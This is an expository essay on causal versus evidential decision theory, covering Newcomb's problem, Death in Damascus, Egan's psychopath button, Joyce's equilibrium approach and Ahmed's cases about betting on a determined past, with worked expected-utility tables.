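# Self-prediction problems for causal decision theory, and proposals to restrict the worlds it considers

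## Causal decision theory and the worlds it considers

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result from her choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected causal results. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that she chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. The two views agree about most choices, because an act's effects are usually what make it good news. They disagree when an act is a sign of a good outcome that it does not cause.

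Cases of that kind led philosophers to develop CDT in the 1970s and remain the main argument for it. Other cases count against CDT because it seems to recommend an act that is sure, or nearly sure, to do worse. In these cases, the agent knows that a fact outside her control predicts or even determines her choice. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment argues that Newcomb cases, the classic test of the two theories, support CDT, while Arif Ahmed's examples support EDT, so neither theory is right about every case. Several philosophers have responded by keeping CDT's central idea but restricting which possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, enter the agent's calculation.

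### Acts, states and outcomes

Philosophers usually set out a decision problem as a table. Each row is an act, something the agent can make true by deciding. Each column is a state, a way the world might be in respects that matter to the result. Each cell is an act-state pair, which fixes an outcome. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she wants it, and has a credence in each state, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by probability. Under both EDT and CDT, the agent should maximise expected utility, but the two theories define the weights differently.

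In an adequate decision table, the columns must be states that are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or not. The reasoning fails because studying raises his chance of passing. Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar example in his lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, to show why the states must be independent of the acts.

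David Lewis met this requirement by building the causal facts into the states themselves. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of which outcome each available act would bring about. The student is unsure which such hypothesis is true, and he can spread his credence over several. Suppose that a pass has utility 10 for him, an evening without study has utility 2, and his credences are the ones at the head of each column:

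| | Passes either way (0.3) | Passes only if he studies (0.6) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Don't study | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Not studying now does worse in the middle column, where he places most of his credence. Studying has an expected utility of 3 + 6 + 0 = 9, and not studying has 3.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 5.

That calculation is CDT in the form that Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, an essay first published in 1981, gave to it. Write C for the agent's credence, K for a dependency hypothesis, and u(A, K) for the utility of the outcome that act A would bring about if K were true. The causal expected utility of A is

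U(A) = Σ C(K) × u(A, K)

where the sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses. The weight on each outcome is the agent's plain credence in K, and it is the same for every act.

In the earliest version of CDT, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent weights each outcome by her credence that it would result if she performed the act. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that this formula agrees with Lewis's as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. There can fail to be such a fact when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a bet might cost $100 and return $1 if a coin lands heads. If no fact settles how the coin would land if the agent bet, she has zero credence in "I would lose $99" and zero credence in "I would lose $100". The earlier formula then values the bet at zero, the same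 as declining it, even though the bet is certain to lose money. Lewis avoided this result by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the chance of each outcome. The simple formula above is enough when every act has one definite outcome under each hypothesis.

EDT differs in one symbol:

V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × u(A, K)

Here C(K | A) is the agent's credence in K given that she does A, which is her credence in K and A together divided by her credence in A. For the student the two formulas give the same answer, provided that his decision to study is no evidence about which of the three hypotheses is true. But an event can be evidence for something it does not influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too. When an act is evidence about K in this way, C(K | A) and C(K) differ, and an agent who follows EDT may choose the act because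 of what it indicates. Lewis called this an irrational policy of "managing the news".

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of disagreement, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, or nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and also that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

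| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns serve as dependency hypotheses, since each fixes what either act would bring about. Let utility equal dollars. If the agent supposes that she will one-box, her credence that the million is there is 0.99; if she supposes that she will two-box, it is 0.01. The EDT values are

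V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. For CDT the relevant number is p, her unconditional credence that the million is in the box:

U(one-boxing) = p × 1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The value of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is. p depends on what she expects herself to do. If she thinks the two choices equally likely, p is 0.5, and the values are 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If she is certain that she will two-box, p falls to 0.01 and the values drop to 10,000 and 11,000. Her opinion about her own choice changes both values by the same amount, so it does not affect their ranking here, although in other problems it does.

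The argument for two-boxing does not need the arithmetic. Either the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. One act causally dominates another if it does better in every state and the acts do not influence which state obtains. Two-boxing meets both conditions. Not studying met only the first for the student who reasoned his way out of it, with "will pass" and "will not pass" as the states. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga counts choosing the dominant option here as a core commitment of CDT.

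The obvious objection to causal decision theory is that one-boxers tend to leave rich and two-boxers poor. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrational choices, which does not make them rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also grant that an agent who expects such a problem does well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition can influence the prediction. By the time she faces the boxes, the prediction has been made and she can no longer influence it. This position is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who judges choices by their winnings. Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers understand the issues very well and still disagree with him.

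The disagreement does not depend on a far-fetched predictor. Suppose that a medical condition causes both an illness and a harmless, attractive habit. The habit is then evidence of the illness but has no effect on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated people each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the two are psychological twins, each one's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's but has no influence on it, so each faces a Newcomb problem. Defenders of CDT therefore treat two-boxing as close to non-negotiable and require any repair of the theory to preserve it.

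### Nearest worlds and small miracles

A dependency hypothesis is in effect a set of counterfactuals, conditionals about what would happen if the agent did this or that. She will perform at most one of these acts, so CDT needs an account of what makes claims about the unperformed ones true. On the usual account, from Stalnaker and Lewis, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds at the nearest world where A holds, meaning the one most similar to the actual world.

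Whether a counterfactual is true depends on which respects of similarity count. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara discusses an example from Frank Jackson. Fred teeters on the edge of a tall building with no net below him, then steps back. It seems true that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. But a friend might insist that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only with a net in place, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. The friend is imagining a different past, in which there was a net. Lewis called counterfactuals like the friend's "backtracking". He argued that only the first kind, which holds the past fixed, shows what an event causes, and this is the kind CDT needs. An agent who backtracked in Newcomb's problem would reason that if she were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there, so she would leave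 the $1,000 behind.

So the nearest world where the agent acts otherwise should share our past. It should also obey our laws, or nothing would follow about what her act would cause. But it can't do both in full if determinism is true, meaning that the past state of the world and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later, including choices. In that case, the agent does what she actually does in every world with exactly our past and laws, so a world where she does something else must differ from ours in its history or break one of our laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes this as a puzzle that pressures philosophers to deny counterfactuals that seem plainly true.

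On Lewis's view, the nearest world where an act occurs matches ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, a local violation of our laws just large enough to bring the act about, and after that, events follow our laws again. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed illustrates this with Richard Nixon and a washing machine. Suppose Nixon does not press the machine's button. In the nearest world where he does, history matches ours until a moment beforehand, when perhaps a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire in our world. He presses the button, and the machine runs normally. If his clothes are clean an hour later in that world, then it is true in ours that they would have been clean if he had pressed the button.

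Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) that in many ordinary cases Lewis's official analysis fails to deliver the asymmetry he wanted, on which later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Cian Dorr has proposed that the nearest world obeys our laws without exception and differs from ours in the microscopic details of its history. These disputes have limited importance for decision theory. McNamara reports that causal decision theorists almost always use Lewis's account by default, and he holds that his own conclusions about CDT would also hold on Dorr's. Ahmed needs only the consequence that the nearest worlds share our past until shortly before the act, which many of Lewis's critics also accept.

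### Worlds the agent knows are not actual

Determinism need not by itself prevent deliberation. Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free, or a proper object of deliberation, even if the past and the laws have settled it. A compatibilist who accepts determinism knows that all but one of her available acts would require a departure from the actual past or laws. She does not know which act is the exception, and in most problems she cannot infer it from the states, so she can weigh them all. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) observe in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that people do not ordinarily treat the result of a roulette wheel as incompatible with any of their options. Someone deciding whether to bet on red can consider betting and winning, betting and losing, and staying out, and for all she knows any of these may happen.

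Things change when the states carry information about the choice. Suppose Ann is about to order tea or coffee. Let T be a proposition about the remote past. Ann knows that the laws guarantee that she orders tea if T is true and coffee if T is false. Her credence in T is 0.6. The table lists her credence in each act-state pair, followed by the pair's weight under each theory when she evaluates that act.

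| Act-state pair | Credence that it is actual | Weight in EDT | Weight in CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, T true | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tea, T false | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Coffee, T true | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coffee, T false | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The CDT weights follow from Lewis's formula. Ann cannot affect the remote past, so the formula uses her credence in T for both acts. The third row then represents a world that shares our past, including T, until shortly before she orders, when a small miracle leads her to order coffee. Ann is certain that this world is not the actual one, since the actual laws have no exceptions. Yet its outcome has a weight of 0.6 in the value of ordering coffee.

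This weighting does no harm if Ann likes tea better whatever the past was like. It could do harm if someone attached a large prize to coffee with T true, a combination she knows she will never get. Ahmed thinks a causal decision theorist must treat the worlds that would obtain if the agent acted otherwise as open to her, even when they are certainly not actual, and that excluding them means giving up CDT. Sandgren and Williamson agree that CDT as Lewis left it gives weight to such worlds, but deny that a causal theory has to. Much of the dispute over self-prediction depends on which of them is right.

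A self-prediction is an agent's belief about what she will choose. She may hold it directly or base it on a fact that she knows settles or indicates her choice. A fact indicates a choice if it makes the choice more likely in her eyes but leaves the alternative possible. The forecast in Newcomb's problem only indicates the choice, because the predictor errs once in a hundred times and any of the four cells of the table might be actual. A fact settles a choice if, together with the laws, it rules the alternative out, as T does for Ann. Lewis's formula does not represent this difference, because the only credence in it is C(K), which does not reflect how K bears on the act. This omission seems right in Newcomb's problem, where the agent should ignore what her act indicates. It is harder to say whether she should also ignore what a fact settles, especially when a case involves both, as in a Newcomb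 problem in which the past has already settled the choice. Some philosophers also doubt that an agent can hold such beliefs about an act while she is still deciding whether to perform it.

Restricting the set of worlds means leaving certain act-state pairs, such as coffee with T true, out of the calculation before comparing the acts by their expected causal results. An excluded pair gets no weight, even if the agent still thinks its state is quite likely.

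## Death in Damascus, the psychopath button and the unpredictable coin

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the agent expects to do. In other problems, her expectation can reverse CDT's ranking of the acts, so that CDT recommends an act only while she doubts that she will perform it. Critics have used this instability to construct several alleged counterexamples to CDT.

### Death in Damascus

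Gibbard and Harper adapted the original case from an old story and published it in 1978, in the same paper as their version of CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo that night. Death finds him there and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo.

Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city where he is on the day. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Nothing he does now can change the entry, so the two possible entries serve as dependency hypotheses. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let q be his credence that the book names Damascus. Then

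U(Aleppo) = 100 × q

U(Damascus) = 100 × (1 − q)

CDT favours whichever city he thinks the book is less likely to name. Suppose Death predicts correctly 95% of the time. If the man expects to stay in Damascus, q is 0.95, and Aleppo is worth 95 against 5 for Damascus. If that persuades him that he will go to Aleppo, q drops to 0.05 and the values swap, so whichever city he expects to choose, CDT favours the other.

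This does CDT little harm by itself. EDT values both cities at 5 and is indifferent between them, and few people have a firm view about where the man should go. But causal decision theorists now have to say which credences the agent should put into the formula if her credences shift while she deliberates, a question they could ignore in Newcomb's problem.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan took up the question in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), using cases about which many people do have a firm view. In one, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if she has to die to bring it about. She is confident that she is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button, although pressing it would not turn her into one.

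| | She is a psychopath | She is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Say that her credence in being a psychopath is 0.05 before she chooses, and 0.95 given that she presses. The value of pressing on her initial credences is

U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

and CDT tells her to press, since refraining is worth 0. Once she expects to press, the value becomes

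U(press) = 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5

EDT uses the second figure from the start and tells her to refrain.

Egan thought pressing is plainly irrational, and the people he asked agreed. His reason was that an agent with two options should not choose "the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". This objection concerns what pressing would cause, so even a convinced two-boxer may share it. A two-boxer who expects an empty box can still say that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than the alternative would. Someone about to press the button cannot say that pressing leaves her better off, because by then she thinks it will kill her.

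Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replies that Egan applies CDT's early endorsement of pressing to a later decision, when the agent's beliefs have changed. At the start she believes that pressing would do some good, and given that belief CDT is right to favour it. When she comes to expect that pressing would kill her, CDT favours refraining. This seems right, but the agent still needs to know when to stop deliberating and act, and if she acts on her first calculation, she presses.

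### Joyce and the search for equilibrium

James Joyce answers in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) that CDT does not license any act until the agent has used all the relevant evidence freely available to her, including her own calculations. If she regards herself as rational and finds that one act looks better, she should become more confident that she will perform it, and more confident of any state the act is a sign of. She should then recalculate, never leaping to certainty, until another calculation would leave her credences unchanged. Joyce uses CDT to choose an act only at this equilibrium.

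The process is easiest to follow in another of Egan's cases, the murder lesion. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives Joyce's version with full statistics. The agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him would be worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve and makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten people without it can, and they always hit.

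The agent is a random member of this population, so she starts with a credence of 0.2 in having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and she becomes more inclined to shoot. But in a hundred people there are 16 shooters with the lesion and 8 without it, so if she became certain that she would shoot, her credence in the lesion would be two thirds and the value of shooting about −16.7. Shooting stops being attractive when her credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, because its value is then 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. At that point her credence that she will shoot is about 0.32, compared with 0.24 at the start.

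The psychopath button also has an equilibrium, at a credence of 1/11 in being a psychopath. In Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is at even credences, where each city is worth 50. Armendt notes that an agent who revises her beliefs in discrete steps may swing back and forth on the way to equilibrium, but will settle there if her adjustments shrink over time.

Joyce's requirement is well motivated, because a rational agent should not ignore evidence she already has. It also answers the simple objection that CDT recommends pressing the button. But it leaves the acts tied, and causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do then. Joyce permits her to pick any of the tied acts. Harper thinks she should choose at random, with chances that match her equilibrium credences. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT determines what she should believe about her choice but not which act she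 should perform. On Joyce's view, then, an agent who has deliberated properly may still press the button, so anyone who shares Egan's intuition that pressing is irrational will be only partly satisfied.

Soares and Levinstein find another odd result in a version of Death in Damascus where Death is a perfect predictor, life is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. At equilibrium, the agent's credence is 0.5005 that she will stay and 0.4995 that she will flee. If she breaks the tie at random, with chances equal to these credences, she flees almost half the time, paying a dollar for a journey that she knows will not save her.

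Ahmed objects that equilibrium is a strange state for a deliberating agent. If pressing and refraining look equally good to her, it is unclear why she should be so confident that she will refrain. She seems to be predicting her behaviour as an onlooker would instead of deciding. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz answers that people can settle on one of two equally good options and then be confident that they will take it. He also accepts that an agent in an unstable problem may have less control than usual. On this view, she controls how inclined she is towards each act, but some process that doesn't involve reasons selects the act itself. This is a real concession, though it may be right about such unusual problems.

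### Ahmed's argument from transitivity

Ahmed has also attacked the intuition about the button directly. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, then Egan's cases do not either. He later supported this with an argument that adds another button. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, calls Egan's original the Death's Head Button and the newcomer the Blue Button. The Blue Button also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is no evidence of being one, and it carries a small fee. With a fee of 1, the outcomes are:

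| | She is a psychopath | She is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Death's Head Button | −100 | 10 |
| Blue Button | −101 | 9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent can only press the Blue Button or refrain. Her credence in being a psychopath stays at 0.05, so the Blue Button is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 101 = 3.5, and everyone can agree that she should press it. Now suppose she must press one of the two buttons. The Death's Head Button does better by 1 whether or not she is a psychopath, and she cannot influence whether she is one, so it causally dominates the Blue Button just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. A causal decision theorist must therefore prefer it. But if the Death's Head Button is better than the Blue Button, and the Blue Button is better than refraining, then by transitivity pressing the Death's Head Button, which Egan called irrational, is better than refraining.

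Noonan accepts the link between the cases but reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that because pressing the Death's Head Button is irrational, two-boxing must be too. If the link holds, a causal decision theorist cannot both share Egan's intuition and keep endorsing two-boxing.

Schwarz denies that it holds, because the value of a button depends on which other options the agent has. When she must press one of the two, she expects to press the Death's Head Button and so thinks she is probably a psychopath. If her credence that she is one is 0.95, the buttons are worth −94.5 and −95.5. When the Blue Button is the only button on offer, that credence is 0.05. The two preferences that Ahmed combines therefore belong to different states of belief. For any single credence, CDT's ranking is transitive because it ranks acts by a number.

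This answers the charge of intransitivity, but Noonan raises a further objection about the case where the agent has all three options at once. Neither pressing the Blue Button nor refraining is evidence that she is a psychopath, so Noonan doesn't see how the mere presence of the Death's Head Button could turn her against the Blue Button. On Schwarz's account it can, because at the equilibrium credence of 1/11 the Death's Head Button and refraining are both worth 0, while the Blue Button is worth −1. To compare the Blue Button with refraining, Noonan uses the agent's credence in being a psychopath given that she does not press the Death's Head Button, which is low. Lewis's formula instead uses her unconditional credence, which takes into account the possibility that she will press it. A causal decision theorist can defend the formula here only by accepting that an act the agent may not perform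 can affect how two others compare.

### Dicing with Death

CDT can use equilibrium to soften its verdict on the button, but this helps much less with the case in Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death*. The agent is again in Damascus, and Death has already written down the city where he predicts she will be. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a fair coin that will send her to Aleppo if it lands heads and keep her in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can predict whether she accepts, but not how the coin lands. If she chooses a city herself, it is almost certainly the one he wrote down.

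With survival worth 100 and a fee of 1, the outcomes are:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Damascus | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −1 | 99 | 99 | −1 |

Wherever Death is, the coin sends her to the other city half the time, so CDT values tossing it at 49 after the fee. CDT values each city at 50 if she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either, and otherwise values one of them at more than 50. It therefore never recommends the coin, whatever she believes about Death's whereabouts and however long she deliberates. Yet about half of those who toss the coin survive, while almost everyone who chooses a city dies. EDT values each city at close to 0 and the coin at 49, and would recommend paying for the coin even if the fee were far higher.

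Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that tossing the coin is the only rational choice. The agent need not pay for randomness if she can toss a coin of her own or make up her mind at random. That helps only if Death cannot foresee the result, and Ahmed's case works only if Death can foresee everything except the merchant's coin. Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe in such a Death. Death could not get this power from statistics about the agent's past, since she has never been in such a situation before, or from simulating her reasoning, since it ends in a tie and she herself cannot tell which option she will then choose.

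The second half of this argument is weak. An agent may be unable to foresee how she will break a tie even though the process in her brain is regular, and a predictor who knew enough about her brain could foresee it. Soares and Levinstein call this kind of choice pseudo-random, meaning that she sees no pattern in it but Death knows how it will turn out.

Lu also tries to explain the intuition away with two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties reads the kicker's muscles and face as she runs up. She has a gadget that will randomise the direction of her kick and leave a small scar. Obviously she should use it, because it stops him from reading her. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now only give her a scar, and that people want the merchant's coin because they confuse Death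 with the goalkeeper who is still watching.

Some people may make that mistake. But if the goalkeeper with closed eyes still stops 99% of ordinary kicks and only half of the random ones, someone who would buy the coin will want the gadget for the same reason. The comparison illustrates Lu's view but gives an opponent little reason to accept it. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly in Ahmed's case, but blames the case, much as two-boxers blame the predictor for their poverty.

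Schwarz examines what Death can predict more closely in a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. He supposes that an agent who follows CDT ends up undecided between the cities and that some process in her then breaks the tie. On the scale used here, the average results for the two theories are:

| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 50 | 49 |
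| The coin only | 50 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better than CDT only when Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin, which is the case Ahmed intended. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. An undecided agent knows that Death has foreseen how the tie will break, so remaining undecided is worth 0 to her. Each city still has a causal expected utility of 50 and tossing the coin has one of 49, so she has reason to lean towards any of the three. But if she becomes certain that she will go to one city, the other looks better, and if she becomes certain that she will toss the coin, either city looks better by 1, so her deliberation has no equilibrium.

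If Schwarz is right, Joyce's requirement means that CDT recommends nothing in the version of the case where a recommendation matters most. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He points out that if tossing the coin meant losing both arms, an agent sure that she was going to toss it would have a fair chance of surviving with her arms if she went straight to Aleppo instead. He suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation here, or that a further rule might select the least bad of the unstable states. Such a rule would select tossing the coin, but the recommendation would then come from that rule, not from CDT.

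Soares and Levinstein conclude that CDT's dependency hypotheses are too limited, because they treat Death's entry as fixed whatever the agent does, even though Death arrived at it by working through the same decision procedure she is now using. An agent following their functional decision theory considers what would happen if that procedure gave a different result in both Death's calculation and her own, and she buys the coin. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a full theory of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. Their theory also recommends one-boxing, so it won't suit someone who wants to keep CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem.

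The trouble arises even if Death is fallible. Suppose he is right with probability a about anyone who chooses a city without the coin. The agent's preference between the cities is unstable whenever a is above 0.5, and EDT recommends the coin once a is above 0.51. If a is 0.6, an agent who rides to Aleppo escapes Death four times in ten, so the world in which she does so may well be the actual one. At even credences, CDT gives that outcome a weight of 0.5 in the value of riding to Aleppo, and EDT gives it 0.4. A theory that excludes only the pairs that would break the laws of nature therefore has nothing to exclude, and it recommends against the coin, as CDT does. To show that CDT goes wrong by counting worlds the agent knows are not actual, a critic needs a case in which some fact settles her choice.

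## Betting on the past

Ahmed gave such a case in 2014, in the article *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* and in *Deterministic cases*, the fifth chapter of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A draft of the article, titled *Causal Decision Theory is false*, contains most of the same argument. In Ahmed's case, Alice must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1.

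| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 looks far more generous, but P is true if and only if the past causes Alice to take Bet 2. She knows this, and she believes both that determinism is true and that she is free to take either bet. Ahmed argues that CDT is false because it recommends Bet 1 when Alice should take Bet 2.

### The proposition Alice bets on

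The argument requires a more precise statement of P than this first one. Suppose Alice takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it, and knows that she will do one or the other. Let T be a moment in the distant past, such as Christmas Day, 10 million BC. P is the proposition that the state of the world at T and the actual laws of nature together determine that Alice lowers her hand. In Ahmed's sense, they determine this if she lowers her hand in every possible world where that state and those laws hold. P does not refer to itself, because it mentions a movement of her hand and not a bet.

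"The actual world" is a rigid designator here, meaning that it refers to the same thing whichever possible world is under discussion. "Benjamin Franklin" is another, since it still refers to Franklin when we imagine that someone else invented bifocals. So when Alice considers a world with different laws, whether P is true there depends only on that world's state at T and our laws. Suppose our laws guarantee that she lowers her hand if a certain electron was in state S at T. Then P is true in every world where the electron was in state S at T, even one where a miracle leads her to raise her hand or where she was never born.

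If P referred to each world's own laws rather than to ours, it would no longer depend on the past alone, and Alice might be able to affect it. In a world where a small miracle leads Alice to raise her hand, our laws have an exception, so they are not the laws of that world. Its own laws and past do not determine that she lowers her hand, so this version of P would be false there even if the world's past matched ours exactly. The two versions always agree in the actual world, so the rigid wording does not affect who in fact wins.

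Alice believes in soft determinism, a view Ahmed adapts from Lewis. It holds that she does freely whatever she actually does, and that some true proposition about the distant past, together with the true laws, determines what she does. This is compatibilism plus the claim that determinism is true. Ahmed does not try to define freedom, because he needs only the consequence that if Alice acts freely, there is some point in her deliberating, and CDT ought to tell her what to do.

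### The argument against CDT

The relevance premise is that CDT, if it is true, gives Alice correct advice. The premise follows from soft determinism as Ahmed understands it. Some causal decision theorists reject it because they think Alice faces no genuine decision. Ahmed answers them partly with a version of the case in which the laws are chancy.

The descriptive premise is that CDT recommends Bet 1. Ahmed works with Gibbard and Harper's version of the theory, so he needs Alice's credence that P would be true if she took each bet. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest worlds where she takes Bet 1 match ours until shortly before she moves her hand, and so do the nearest worlds where she takes Bet 2. All these worlds therefore match one another at T, and P is either true in all of them or false in all of them. Alice can follow this reasoning, so she should be equally confident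 that P would be true whichever bet she took. Call that credence p. If utility equals dollars,

U(Bet 1) = p × 10 − (1 − p) × 1 = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10

Bet 1 scores 9 higher than Bet 2 whatever p is. The result also does not depend on Gibbard and Harper's formula. Alice cannot affect whether P is true, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way, so it causally dominates Bet 2. Ahmed thinks any theory worth calling causal has to prefer the dominant act.

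Joyce's requirement that deliberation reach equilibrium softened CDT's verdict on the psychopath button, but it doesn't change CDT's recommendation here. If Alice becomes sure that she will take Bet 1, p falls to 0, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth −10. If she becomes sure that she will take Bet 2, p rises to 1, so Bet 1 is worth 10 and Bet 2 is worth 1. CDT prefers Bet 1 in both cases.

The normative premise is that Alice should take Bet 2. If she lowers her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, they did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. Anyone in her position would get the same results, and Alice can work this out in advance. A bookmaker who kept offering the bets could take an unlimited amount of money from someone who always chose Bet 1. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*,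 Kment agrees that only Bet 2 is rational. He calls Bet 1 self-undermining and compares it to a bet that you are not taking that very bet.

Only the guarantee that Bet 2 wins depends on determinism. If our laws and the past determine that Alice lowers her hand, she lowers it, because the laws are true. So if she raises it, P is false and she loses Bet 1, whether or not determinism is true. Kment notes that in the published case, Ahmed stipulates only that the agent is highly confident of determinism. A little doubt about determinism means that Bet 2 is no longer certain to win, but Bet 1 is still certain to lose.

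### A bet against the laws

Ahmed also redescribes the bets, to make the intuition more vivid rather than to argue for it. Consider the nearest world where Alice takes Bet 1. If she actually takes Bet 1, that is the actual world, where the laws hold, P is false and she loses $1. If she actually takes Bet 2, then P is true, and the nearest world where she takes Bet 1 has the same past plus a small miracle. In that world she wins $10, but our laws fail. So among the worlds that CDT uses to evaluate Bet 1, she wins only where the laws fail. By parallel reasoning, Bet 2 wins where they hold and loses where they fail. The payoffs therefore also fit this table:

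| | Our laws hold for the next five minutes | Our laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Seen this way, Bet 1 is a $1 bet, at odds of 10 to 1, that the laws of nature will fail within five minutes, which Alice is certain will not happen.

A causal decision theorist can object that these columns are not proper states because they are not independent of the acts. If Alice actually takes Bet 2, the laws hold, but they would have failed if she had taken Bet 1. The student who decided not to study made a similar mistake by treating states that depended on his choice as independent of it. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it is uncomfortable to make because it relies on the claim that the laws would have failed if Alice had moved her hand the other way. That is an odd claim to make about someone who has no power over the laws.

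### Striking two cells from the table

Many causal decision theorists prefer to deny the descriptive premise. Alice is certain of determinism, so she is certain that she will not take Bet 1 with P true or Bet 2 with P false. If those two outcomes are not open to her, they should not be in the table. The remaining outcomes are a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so CDT recommends Bet 2.

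Ahmed replies that the formula of CDT does not allow striking out the two cells. Before she decides, Alice has some credence that she will take Bet 2 and that P is true, so she has some credence in P. By the argument about nearest worlds, she must have the same credence that P would be true if she took Bet 1, which is the weight CDT gives to winning $10. By similar reasoning, CDT gives weight to losing $10 with Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that striking out the cells means abandoning CDT, since the theory has to weigh what would happen if Alice acted otherwise, even in worlds that are certainly not actual.

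The whole case for Bet 1 comes from those two cells, whose outcomes Alice is certain will not occur. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take either bet, so that p is 0.5. Bet 1 is then worth 4.5 and Bet 2 is worth −4.5. The $10 prize contributes 5 to Bet 1's value, and the $10 loss contributes −5 to Bet 2's. Removing those contributions leaves Bet 1 with only a loss and Bet 2 with only a gain.

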